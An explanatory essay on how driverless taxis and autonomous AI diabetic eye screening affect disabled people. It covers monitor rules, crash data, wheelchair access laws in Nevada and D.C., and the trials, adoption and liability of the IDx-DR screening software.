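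A monitored taxi would probably turn away fewer guide dogs than Uber drivers do. An Uber driver uses his own car, cleans up the dog hair himself and can cancel a trip, while a monitor would earn an hourly wage in the company's car and the company's software would choose the passengers. Stanley still might not get what she valued most about the Phoenix ride. She wrote that she feels far less safe with a driver who resents her presence than in a car designed for safety, and a resentful monitor could make her feel unsafe too.

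A court order or well-enforced settlement under the existing law against refusals would help blind people in every city where Uber and Lyft operate, including those that Waymo may not reach for years. But drivers would still have to be caught individually, after the passenger has missed her appointment. A driverless taxi has no driver who could refuse her. BikeMN, which is cautious about the cars, said it took seriously disabled people's testimony that driverless taxis could help passengers avoid discrimination.

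### What the crash figures compare

A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by car insurers, found that Waymo's vehicles had a lower crash involvement rate than cars driven by people, Rogelberg reported. The source matters because the institute, unlike Waymo, does not sell rides. This rate normally counts every crash a vehicle is in, whoever caused it, so a car can lower it by avoiding other people's mistakes as well as its own.

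Waymo's own figures are consistent with this. The company estimates that by December 2025 its cars had been in 304 fewer crashes with injuries, and 35 fewer that injured pedestrians, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The pedestrian figure is relevant to the worry that people outside the car take on risk without getting a ride. But these totals grow as the fleet drives further, even if the cars get no safer. They also come mostly from warm cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles, while Minneapolis has snow, ice and long winters, and Waymo had only been testing there since the previous month.

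Neither comparison directly tests the ordinance. Testing whether a monitor makes a Waymo safer would require comparing Waymos with and without monitors on similar roads. The published figures compare driverless Waymos with ordinary drivers, which is the right comparison only if the rule keeps Waymo out and people take an Uber instead.

Suppose, hypothetically, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, driverless taxis have 1, and driverless taxis with a monitor on board have 0.8. If the company accepts the rule, monitors prevent 0.2 crashes per million miles. If it stays away and its passengers travel with human drivers, there are 3 more crashes per million miles. With these numbers, the rule increases injury crashes on average if the chance that the company stays away is above about 6%.

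Now suppose the cars do badly in snow, with 5 crashes per million miles when driverless and 2 with a monitor. The rule would prevent 3 crashes per million miles if the company accepts it and 1 if the company stays away, so it would improve safety either way. The disagreement about safety in Minneapolis therefore depends largely on how well the cars drive in winter, which supervised tests can measure before anyone decides whether to require monitors permanently.

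### Failures a monitor could have prevented

Low average crash rates can hide particular weaknesses. The San Francisco power cut put out traffic lights and stalled Waymo's cars, and the company temporarily suspended its service. Waymo has also recalled its entire US fleet because a software fault let cars drive at speed in freeway work zones. MPR News linked the recall to critics' safety concerns. Flooded roads are another worry because software might mistake deep water for a wet surface.

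The judgements in this table assume a monitor who is awake and watching.

| Failure | What a monitor could do | Would it plausibly have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars stalled in a power cut | Take the wheel and drive off | Yes, in nearly every case |
| Car in the way of emergency crews | Move it when asked | Yes |
| Car passing a stopped school bus | Brake on seeing the bus | Often, but with only seconds to act |
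| Car at speed in a freeway work zone | Brake or steer on seeing the cones | Often, but with very little time |
| Car entering a flooded road | Stop or turn round | Sometimes; people also misjudge depth |

At the Minneapolis hearing, resident Phoenix Stremski described this kind of rescue. She said that her Tesla had tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch during road construction season, and that she takes over in tricky conditions. Tesla sells its driving software for use with an attentive driver, so her experience is weak evidence of how often a Waymo would make the same mistake, but it does show that a person in the seat can correct a dangerous software error.

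Stremski, however, was watching the road in her own car and had every reason to. A monitor paid to watch a car that almost never errs has a much duller job. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. We can't infer from one death how often monitors fail, but the better a car drives itself, the harder it is for a monitor to stay alert for its mistakes.

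The power cut is the strongest argument for having someone on board, because even an inattentive monitor has plenty of time to take over a stalled car. It is also the easiest problem to handle without a monitor. One technician can move several stalled cars in turn, and software that treats a dead traffic light as a stop sign could keep many of them moving. Either would cost far less than a monitor in each car every hour of the year, although emergency crews might have to wait longer for a technician than for a monitor already in the car.

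School buses and work zones are different because nobody outside the car is likely to react fast enough. If the software handles them wrongly, Waymo can correct the fault across the whole fleet with one software change, while monitors would have to catch it every time it occurred. But until Waymo discovers the fault, children getting off a bus and workers on a freeway are relying on the software alone, and an attentive monitor would give them some protection that remote staff cannot.

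## Wheelchair users and the help a driver gives

A monitor in a driverless taxi is there to watch the road, while an ordinary taxi driver can also help passengers get in and out. Someone who travels seated in a powered wheelchair may need the driver to lower a ramp and strap the chair to the floor. Removing the driver can therefore exclude her, just as a rule requiring a licensed driver can exclude a blind person.

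### What drivers do besides driving

Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026) point out in *Navigating Toward AI* that without a driver, passengers with physical disabilities must find the car, get in, secure any mobility aid, move to a seat or fasten their wheelchair's restraints, and get out safely, all without help.

| Driver's job | Who depends on it most | What might replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
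| Lowering a ramp | People who stay in their wheelchairs | A powered ramp and a suitable kerb |
| Securing the wheelchair and its occupant | The same people, especially those with limited use of their hands | Automatic restraints |
| Loading a folded wheelchair or walker | People who can move to a car seat but cannot lift the device | More floor space, or an attendant |
| Finding the passenger at pickup | Blind and low-vision people | A sound from the car and directions by phone |
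| Guiding the passenger to the door | Blind people, and some people with cognitive disabilities | An exact drop-off point and walking directions |
| Helping in an emergency | Anyone who cannot get out alone, or cannot see or hear instructions | Accessible door releases, several ways to reach an operator, and rescue crews |

A powered ramp replaces only part of the help a driver gives. One wheelchair user who tried a demonstration vehicle told Heydarian and colleagues that the ramp has to meet the kerb, because a ramp that comes down at street level is steep and unsafe. Emergencies are probably even harder to handle without a driver, because a remote assistant can talk to a passenger after a crash but cannot unstrap her chair and push it away from a fire.

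Wheelchair users cannot count on human drivers either. Kelly Mack, who lives in Washington, D.C., expects drivers to cancel most of the wheelchair-accessible Ubers and Lyfts she orders, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*. The city's paratransit, a door-to-door service for disabled people, must be booked at least a day ahead. Mack and her husband once had to go to the airport a day before an early flight because paratransit could not guarantee them an accessible vehicle.

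### Driverless fleets without ramps

*Tesla confirms purpose-built wheelchair-accessible Robotaxi is under development* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that no American driverless taxi operator had solved wheelchair access by July 2026. *特斯拉正开发轮椅无障碍自动驾驶汽车* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, makes the more cautious claim that no American company could serve wheelchair users without a driver across its whole fleet. That would allow for a few accessible cars in a larger fleet. Among the best-known vehicles, Waymo's Jaguars and Zeekrs are not wheelchair-accessible, and nobody can roll a wheelchair into Tesla's Model Y or Cybercab.

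Some wheelchair users can still ride by moving to a car seat and stowing their chair. Tesla has advertised the Cybercab's seats as close to wheelchair height, which makes the move easier, and has put braille on the car's controls. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in September 2026, according to Moon's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026). In July, Tesla told D.C. council members that it was developing an accessible driverless vehicle but gave no timeline or details, according to Electrek's *Tesla says it’s building a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi in Texas*.

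In some cities, Waymo offers wheelchair users a separate vehicle with a human driver. For someone who needs help with ramps and straps, this is currently more useful than any of its driverless cars, but it depends on the company finding enough drivers and vehicles. Waymo offered no such alternative when it launched in Atlanta, according to Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund rejects the use of separate vehicles, saying that "separate is neither cheaper nor equal".

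### The complaint in Nevada

Nevada requires driverless taxi companies to provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle on request, but they can use a contractor with human drivers to do so. In August 2026 the state allowed Waymo to deploy 1,000 driverless vehicles around Las Vegas. Days later, Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, filed an emergency petition to halt the launch, arguing that Waymo had broken the law by not arranging accessible rides. In September, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* that Waymo still had no contractor in the state.

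Waymo replied that it would "comply with applicable Nevada accessibility requirements" and was working towards driverless cars for all riders. Getting a permit does not in itself deny anyone a ride, so whether Waymo broke the law may depend on what happens when a wheelchair user asks for one. The state's transport authority said it did not have to answer petitions once it had made a decision. But Nevada law allows 15 days to ask for a reversal, and Fitzgerald calculated that Brickl filed on time.

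Even if Brickl wins, wheelchair users may get only a van with a human driver. She considers this a loophole because such rides can cost more and take longer to arrive. She also fears that driverless taxis will draw passengers and fares away from public transport, which wheelchair users can already use. The evidence Fitzgerald links to comes from Uber and Lyft trips, so it makes this danger plausible but doesn't measure the effect of driverless cars.

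### What blind riders told the American Foundation for the Blind

Blind people can usually get into the cars that exclude Brickl, but getting in is only part of the trip. Between July and October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed 1,070 AI users with disabilities or health conditions and 665 without. People could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results, and Heydarian and colleagues published the full transport results.

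The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample. The American Foundation for the Blind's *New AFB Survey Seeks Better Understanding of AI Usage* invited any adult living in the United States. Freedom Scientific (2025), which makes screen-reading software, publicised the study on its podcast, and Access Ready Strategic (2025), a disability access group, promoted it in a press release. A version of the invitation reposted on a blog, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is transforming the way we live, work, and connect* (2025), sought people without disabilities. Recruiting this way probably brought in many people who were comfortable with technology or already in touch with disability organisations. At least 72% of participants had a bachelor's degree.

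Only 165 participants had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, 35 of them blind or with low vision. Of those 35, 17 (49%) called the experience fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. The difference was statistically significant, but the exact figure of 49% deserves little weight because, even if the 35 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

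The vehicles differed too. Among all 165 riders, 56% had used a Waymo and 41% a "self-driving Tesla". Tesla's taxi service was very new in 2025, so many of the Tesla trips were probably in private cars with someone in the driver's seat. That person could have helped a blind rider find the car or the door. If so, the survey understates how hard it is to travel alone.

Blind riders' most common problems were finding the car, a lack of sounds to guide them, and pickup and drop-off points, including finding a safe place to get out. One said the app relied on a map pin to set the destination and that the car's screens were unusable without sight. Another had been "dropped off nowhere near my actual destination" more times than they could count, and said feedback had changed nothing. A blind passenger who gets out on the wrong corner can't look around for the right building and may not know which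 way to start walking.

Only 9 of the 159 participants with physical disabilities (6%) had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 11% of participants without disabilities. Heydarian and colleagues think many could not get into the cars. This is likely, but the survey did not test it against other explanations, such as living outside the service areas or cost. Only 36% of all riders could afford a self-driving vehicle whenever they needed one, and 22% of disabled riders could not afford to ride again.

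AFB's campaigning also cites a figure on people's hopes for self-driving vehicles. Heydarian and colleagues report that 74% of blind and low-vision participants considered it somewhat or extremely important for companies to develop these vehicles, compared with 41% of sighted participants. They asked everyone in the survey this question, and most had never ridden in one. Public transport had more support in the same survey, with 92% of disabled participants rating it extremely important, so many blind people evidently want both.

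### Blind people and wheelchair users before Congress

Organisations for blind people and wheelchair users have agreed on a set of demands. On 4 February 2026 the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026), a coalition of national groups, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee. The 19 signatories included the American Council of the Blind, AFB, Paralyzed Veterans of America and the United Spinal Association.

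The coalition asked Congress to make sure that self-driving vehicles could carry people seated in their wheelchairs, that passengers with sensory or cognitive disabilities could use the controls, and that the vehicles could detect disabled pedestrians. It said research and recent anecdotes suggested that developers were not training all of these vehicles to recognise people in wheelchairs or with service animals. It also wanted the US Access Board, the federal agency that writes accessibility standards, to draft some for self-driving vehicles, and a deadline for government departments to adopt them.

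The letter's signatories also asked for a ban on disability discrimination in licensing, which is the main aim of the AV Accessibility Act. But they did not want federal law to stop states and cities from setting stricter accessibility rules. Cities such as New York and Chicago already require accessible service from taxis and ride-hailing companies.

The interests of blind passengers and wheelchair users can diverge if Congress grants only some of these demands. A broad federal override, for example, could free blind passengers from licence requirements but stop cities from requiring ramps. State overrides can hurt wheelchair users in the same way. Wheelchair Travel blames Georgia's laws for Waymo's launch in Atlanta without an accessible alternative, because they blocked local rules and contained no accessibility requirement of their own.

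Blind people and wheelchair users can disagree about delaying driverless cars. A blind person loses possible trips for each month that ordinary driverless cars stay off the road. Someone who cannot leave her wheelchair loses nothing from the delay, and an early launch could even harm her if the new service takes customers from the taxis she uses. In D.C., taxis provide about 96% of wheelchair-accessible for-hire rides, more than 166,000 of them in 2025, and taxi companies must make 20% of their fleets accessible. If those companies shrink, the number of accessible taxis may fall too.

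Requiring a monitor would not settle this disagreement. A monitor in a Jaguar without a ramp could help a blind passenger find the door but could not get a 150-kilogram powered wheelchair into the car. The wheelchair user needs a different vehicle and a person or machine to secure her chair in it.

### The deadline in the District of Columbia's bill

The D.C. Council faced this choice with Bill 26-0684, which committee chair Charles Allen introduced in 2026 to allow commercial driverless services (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*). The first version did not require wheelchair-accessible cars. At the July hearing, Mack asked the council to require them so that disabled people would not have to sue for access. Stanley supported the bill. Heidi Case, a wheelchair user, said campaigners like her supported other disabled people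 getting what they needed but wanted the companies' duties to cover everyone.

In its *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026), the American Foundation for the Blind encouraged the DC council to allow autonomous vehicle services but require accessible apps, controls and emergency exits. Although the foundation represents blind people, it also wanted companies to provide a growing number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles, eventually including driverless ones.

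Allen's revised bill, dated 9 November, would have required companies to start adding wheelchair-accessible driverless cars by 1 January 2032, or 18 months after the city certified that one had entered commercial service elsewhere in the country, whichever came first. These cars would have had to make up 20% of each fleet by 2034, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). The bill also capped fleets at 200 cars per company and 800 across the city. A company at its cap would have needed 40 accessible cars, and the whole city at most 160.

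Rogers did not expect paid service before 2028, even if the council passed the bill in 2026. A blind passenger could then have started riding up to four years before someone who stays in her wheelchair could. Banning any launch until an accessible car was ready would have removed that gap, but perhaps only by making the blind passenger wait too. The ban would have helped the wheelchair user only if it made companies build the car sooner. One city with room for 800 driverless taxis probably has little power to speed up that work, which is a good reason for a national standard.

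The revised bill did offer wheelchair users some help sooner. For the first three years, a quarter of the fee revenue left after running costs would have gone to improving transport for disabled people, and half after that. The city would also have had to eliminate the difference in waiting times for wheelchair users across all taxis and ride-hailing services, including those with human drivers. More money could help with the shortage of drivers. DFHV (2026), the city's department for taxis and ride-hailing, reported that one D.C. pilot provided 341 accessible trips and paid $5,433 in incentives, or roughly $16 a trip.

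None of this became law. The bill failed in committee three days after the date on the revised draft, as Bash reported.

### Can companies add access later?

Companies can add some kinds of access later. A software update can make a car play a sound at pickup or improve the walking directions in an app. Better drop-off points may also need changes to the kerb and the stopping rules, but they do not require a new vehicle.

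A wheelchair user needs a vehicle with a high enough doorway, enough floor space and a floor that a ramp can reach at a safe angle. Electric cars usually have bulky batteries under the floor, which can make this harder to provide. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities says that modifications such as ramps often nearly double the price wheelchair users pay for a vehicle, and can weaken its protection in a crash. Converting thousands of driverless taxis after they enter service would probably be expensive and possibly unsafe.

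Companies could introduce ramps when they replace their cars with a new model. Waymo told the D.C. Council that it does not make vehicles and could not find a fully accessible electric one that also suited its technology. That is a reasonable explanation for a company that buys its cars, but it does not apply to companies that design their own. Amazon designed a vehicle specifically for its Zoox taxi service, and Tesla designed the Cybercab without a steering wheel, yet neither vehicle can take a passenger seated in her wheelchair. General Motors developed a concept for a wheelchair-accessible driverless taxi but abandoned it in 2024 when it stopped funding the project.

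Wheelchair users also have good reason to doubt a promise without a deadline, given the history of ride-hailing. D.C. let Uber and Lyft operate without requiring accessible rides, which the head of its taxi department now calls a "big flaw". Ohio in 2015 and Florida in 2017 passed statewide rules for ride-hailing companies without an accessibility requirement, and Wheelchair Travel reports that neither state has any wheelchair-accessible Uber or Lyft service.

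## Diabetic eye exams read by software alone

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Some vessels leak, others close, and fragile new ones may grow and bleed. More than a quarter of Americans with diabetes have this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, according to the American College of Physicians' *More than a quarter of diabetes patients have diabetic retinopathy, study estimates* (2023). It usually causes no symptoms early on, when treatment works best, so American guidelines recommend a yearly eye exam for adults with diabetes.

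Many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined for diabetic eye disease. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, cite a national exam rate of 58.3%, but found that only 42.2% of diabetic patients at Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large health system based in Baltimore, had the exam in 2019. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* reports US rates as low as 20%. The estimates differ partly because they cover different patients.

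The people who miss exams are often poor. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports that 35 of the 164 young people with diabetes in the study had never had an eye exam. Those 35 were more likely than the others to be Black or Hispanic, to live on less than $50,000 a year and to have Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They had also had diabetes for less time, the only difference that still predicted a missed exam when the researchers considered all the factors together. Families commonly mention transport, the time a second appointment takes and confusion about whether they need the exam. Even when a specialist has appointments available, a parent who can't take another morning off work can't use them.

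### From photograph to referral

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, moves the exam to the clinic where patients already get their diabetes care. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Staff can learn to take these photographs in four hours of training.

The software first checks the photographs for focus, exposure, colour and area covered. If they fail, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, she widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries up to three more times. Separate detectors then search the photographs for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result.

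Within a minute, the clinic learns whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs a specialist or should return for another test in 12 months. A patient whose photographs remain unreadable is also referred. This is autonomous medical AI, which means people act on the software's result without a clinician checking it first. A doctor still receives the result and advises the patient, but nobody has to read the photographs.

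### What the pivotal trial measured

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the system. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of each retina, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results.

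Among the 819 people with complete results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) was 90.7%. It flagged everyone whose retinopathy was at least moderately advanced, but missed 3 of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

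The company had discussed minimum thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. Both estimates met these thresholds, but the margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below 85%. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, since it only had to rule out a sensitivity as low as 75% and a specificity as low as 77.5%.

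Ophthalmologists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking into the eye caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged against a similar standard. Those studies involved different patients, so they can't show that the software is better than a doctor, but they suggest that a doctor might also have missed some of the cases the software missed.

The number of errors in a clinic depends on how many of its patients have the eye disease. The researchers deliberately recruited some people at higher risk. Among the 500 they recruited without selecting for risk, 97 (about 20%) had more than mild disease. The table applies the trial's adjusted accuracy to 1,000 patients with readable photographs.

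| Patients with more than mild disease | Cases caught | Cases missed | False referrals | Correctly cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 | 816 |
| 20% | 174 | 26 | 74 | 726 |
| 30% | 262 | 38 | 65 | 635 |

If 20% of patients have the disease, the software refers 248 people, about 70% of whom have it. If 10% do, almost half the referrals are false alarms. In the trial, the software could not read the photographs of about 4% of patients, who would need referrals too.

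### The FDA's conditions

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the authorisation to use with one model of camera. The rule the FDA created for this type of device, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires clinical testing under realistic conditions, a training programme for operators and evidence that the training works. The developer must also define in advance which software changes could affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The label must include the accuracy figures and a warning that the device does not screen for other diseases.

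A developer has to supply this evidence for its own product, and for good reason. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) found that another company's software caught only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) in an Indian public clinic. Three systems now have FDA clearance, according to *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* in Retinal Physician. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer of one of them, AEYE-DS, tested it in more than 1,200 patients across three studies.

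The FDA accepted that IDx-DR would miss some cases. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test could catch the missed cases, and the agency expected some patients to see an eye doctor in the meantime. Both arguments are weakest for the people who most need the software, because they skip yearly exams.

A second test also helps less than it might seem, because the software would probably repeat its mistake on an eye that hadn't changed. When researchers photographed 24 people ten times each, the software gave 23 of them the same result every time. Two tests in a row would therefore probably miss more than the 1.6% of cases expected if each test missed 12.8% independently. A later test helps mainly because the disease has had time to become more obvious, so a clinic that uses the software needs a reliable way to call patients back.

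### Do more people get examined?

In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a Johns Hopkins diabetes centre to either an immediate eye exam by software or a referral that came with a handout and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. All 81 patients in the software group completed an exam. In the referral group, 18 of 82 (22%) completed one within six months.

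The 100% was close to guaranteed because staff did the exam at the visit where patients enrolled. The 22% is more revealing because these families had agreed to join a study about eye exams and received more encouragement than clinics normally give, yet most still didn't go.

Of the 25 patients who tested positive with the software, 16 (64%) then saw an eye care provider. But compared with a retina specialist's reading of the same photographs, the software's specificity was 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positives were false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem in young people because few of them have the disease. The FDA has not authorised IDx-DR for anyone under 22.

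Clinics could instead send the photographs to a human reader elsewhere, which would keep the specialist's sign-off and spare patients a trip. ACCESS did not test this option, but a trial in Rwanda tested something similar. Researchers randomly assigned 275 patients flagged by software either to get that result at once or to wait for a human grader, which Wolf and colleagues say took three to five days. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, according to the 2025 review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. The difference was only just statistically significant, so its size is uncertain. The trial is still the most direct evidence here that waiting for a sign-off can reduce attendance, since both groups had their photographs taken in the same way.

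### The Johns Hopkins clinics

Johns Hopkins Medicine began putting the software in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. Huang and colleagues compared those clinics with those that never got it, using records of more than 17,000 patients in each of 2019 and 2021. The share of patients examined, by software or by an ophthalmologist, rose from 46.1% to 54.5% in clinics with the software and stayed at about 40% in the others. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the clinics with the software improved by 7.6 percentage points more than the others.

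| Patient group | Change with the software (percentage points) | Change without it (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black or African American | +12.2 | −0.6 |
| White | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Asian | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Medicaid | +13.7 | −4.9 |
| Military insurance | +2.8 | −0.1 |
| Preferred language not English | +2.8 | +0.7 |
| Most deprived quarter of neighbourhoods | +9.9 | −2.6 |
| Least deprived quarter | +0.5 | +1.3 |

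Huang and colleagues suggest that distrust of AI could explain why some groups gained little. For Asian patients and those with military insurance, a simpler possible explanation is that more than 60% were already having exams in 2019. That doesn't explain the result for patients who preferred another language, whose exam rate started at 45.5%. But the clinics with the software had only about 120 of these patients, so the estimate is very rough.

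The health system did not choose the clinics at random, and the pandemic may have affected them differently. Nearly all the patients lived in metropolitan areas. The results support the idea that saving people a second appointment helps, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps a rural patient four hours from a specialist. Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics* describes the design of a randomised trial at two clinics in San Diego County that serve low-income patients. The trial should add better evidence on poverty, though not on distance.

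The number of extra cases found depends heavily on whether clinics use the software for people who would otherwise go unexamined. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, specialists catch every case they examine, and the share of patients examined rises from 46.1% to 54.5%, as it did in these clinics. If specialists keep examining the patients they saw before, the software examines 84 new people and finds about 15 extra cases. If the software replaces the specialists entirely, the same rise in exams increases the total only from about 92 cases to 95. The gain from replacement would be larger if the specialists were less accurate.

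### Freeing specialists in Bangladesh

Software can also help by sending fewer healthy people to specialists. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested this at an eye clinic in Bangladesh where demand far exceeded capacity. The trial covered 105 clinic days. On a randomly chosen set of those days, eligible diabetic patients whom the software cleared could go home without seeing a specialist. On the others, everyone saw one.

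The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour on the software days and 1.14 on the others, a gain of 40%. The specialists saw about 1.12 diabetic patients an hour either way, and the gain came from the 331 people whom the software sent home. Other patients took their places, and the specialists' caseload became more complex, but the number of treatments scheduled per day did not rise. The trial involved only three specialists in one health system.

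Many of the researchers who produced this evidence have a financial interest in the software. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, paid for the pivotal trial. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, is a co-author of that trial as well as ACCESS, the Johns Hopkins comparison and the Bangladesh study. In the pivotal trial, an outside contractor kept the company from accessing the software and results until the data were final, so tampering with the accuracy figures is unlikely. A favourable choice of comparison is harder to guard against, and neither ACCESS nor the Johns Hopkins study compared the software with its closest competitor, remote reading by people.

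### From a positive result to treatment

Diabetic eye exams prevent vision loss only if treatment follows. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 Johns Hopkins patients referred to eye specialists either by a doctor or after a software exam. African American patients were more likely to see the specialist if they were referred through the software programme. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes this as a greater chance of getting a referral, but every patient in the study already had one. Leong and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and advise caution.

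The 2026 meta-analysis *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pooled six studies of other programmes. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI-assisted screening as under the usual arrangements. The effect varied widely, and four of the six programmes also used the immediate screening result to encourage patients to attend. The clinics that gained most had stopped referring everyone routinely and referred only those who needed it. Better-organised care therefore explains some of the increase.

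The evidence on vision loss itself comes from a model. The summary of *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* on Digital Diagnostics' website estimates that 1,535 of every 100,000 patients would lose vision within five years with software screening, compared with 1,625 with exams by eye care providers. If the model's assumptions hold, software screening would prevent vision loss in about one more patient per 1,100 than provider exams would.

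### Why so few clinics use it

Five years after the authorisation, hardly any American patients with diabetes had had an exam of this kind. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes a study of about five million patients with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. Only 0.09% had received an AI exam since billing for it began in 2021, and the yearly rate stayed at about 58 per 100,000 through 2023. Those figures would miss exams that clinics did not bill for. The manufacturer has since reported that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but that count doesn't measure how often they use it.

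Where clinics did use AI, it seems to have reached people who often miss out on eye exams. Almost half of the patients examined with AI were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of eye imaging.

Cameras are part of the problem, but probably not all of it. Use of remote reading by people, which also requires a camera in the clinic, rose by 185% between 2021 and 2023, while use of AI exams stayed flat. Payment rates may explain some of the difference. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, set its national rate for the AI exam at $45.36 in 2021, while the median rate negotiated by private insurers was $127.81.

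Suppose a camera and installation cost $20,000, and staff time and software fees come to $25 an exam. A clinic with 200 diabetic patients would recover its costs in about one year at the private rate and about five at the Medicare rate. These costs are invented, but small clinics with many publicly insured patients likewise take longer to recover theirs. Because clinics serving poor, rural and minority patients have been slower to adopt the technology, Digital Diagnostics has funded a test of a cheaper version with a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes it.

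Stanford's health system needed about a year to fit the software into its computer systems, according to KFF Health News. AJMC (2026) reported that Canada has no billing rate for the exam. *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026) describes the economic value of this screening for American health systems as still poorly defined, which gives a cautious hospital manager a reason to wait.

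A shortage of specialists can also limit the benefit. With the trial's accuracy and a 20% disease rate, screening 1,000 people produces about 280 referrals, including those with unreadable photographs. That is far fewer than if specialists examined all 1,000, but if only 200 of them were seeing a specialist before, the clinic now needs more appointments, and some people will learn that they have a disease no nearby specialist has time to treat.

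### Who answers for a missed case

A primary care doctor who uses the software passes on a result she probably cannot check. If she were liable for its mistakes, she would have good reason to send every photograph to a specialist, and specialist sign-off would return without any law requiring it. The manufacturer of IDx-DR therefore accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, which also gives it a financial reason to keep missed cases low. The 2026 article *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

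A contract between a company and a clinic may settle who pays without making it easier for the patient to claim compensation. She would probably still have to show that the software was wrong and that earlier treatment would have saved her sight, perhaps years after the photographs were taken. The doctor presumably remains responsible for her own mistakes, such as failing to pass on a referral or using the software on someone the label excludes.

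### The eye diseases it doesn't look for

A specialist examining a diabetic patient may also notice glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, or macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. IDx-DR reports only diabetic disease. In the pivotal trial, it cleared 6 of the 819 people despite an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. The software also cleared 13 people with possible signs of macular degeneration. In total, it cleared about 23 of every 1,000 people screened despite signs a specialist might have wanted to follow up.

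This is a real loss for someone who would otherwise have had a full exam. The main danger for everyone else is again false reassurance. The FDA tried to prevent this by requiring the warning about other diseases, and the label includes an instruction to see an eye care provider about glaucoma. A warning may do little for a patient who already could not get to that provider.

In the ACCESS survey, 85% of patients examined by the software said they would be likely to choose it next time, and 57% said they would be likely to choose an eye care provider, so many would evidently accept both. Their clinics have less reason to arrange both, because a software exam already counts towards the yearly eye exam measure for American health plans. Recording full exams by eye care providers separately would at least show whether patients are giving them up.

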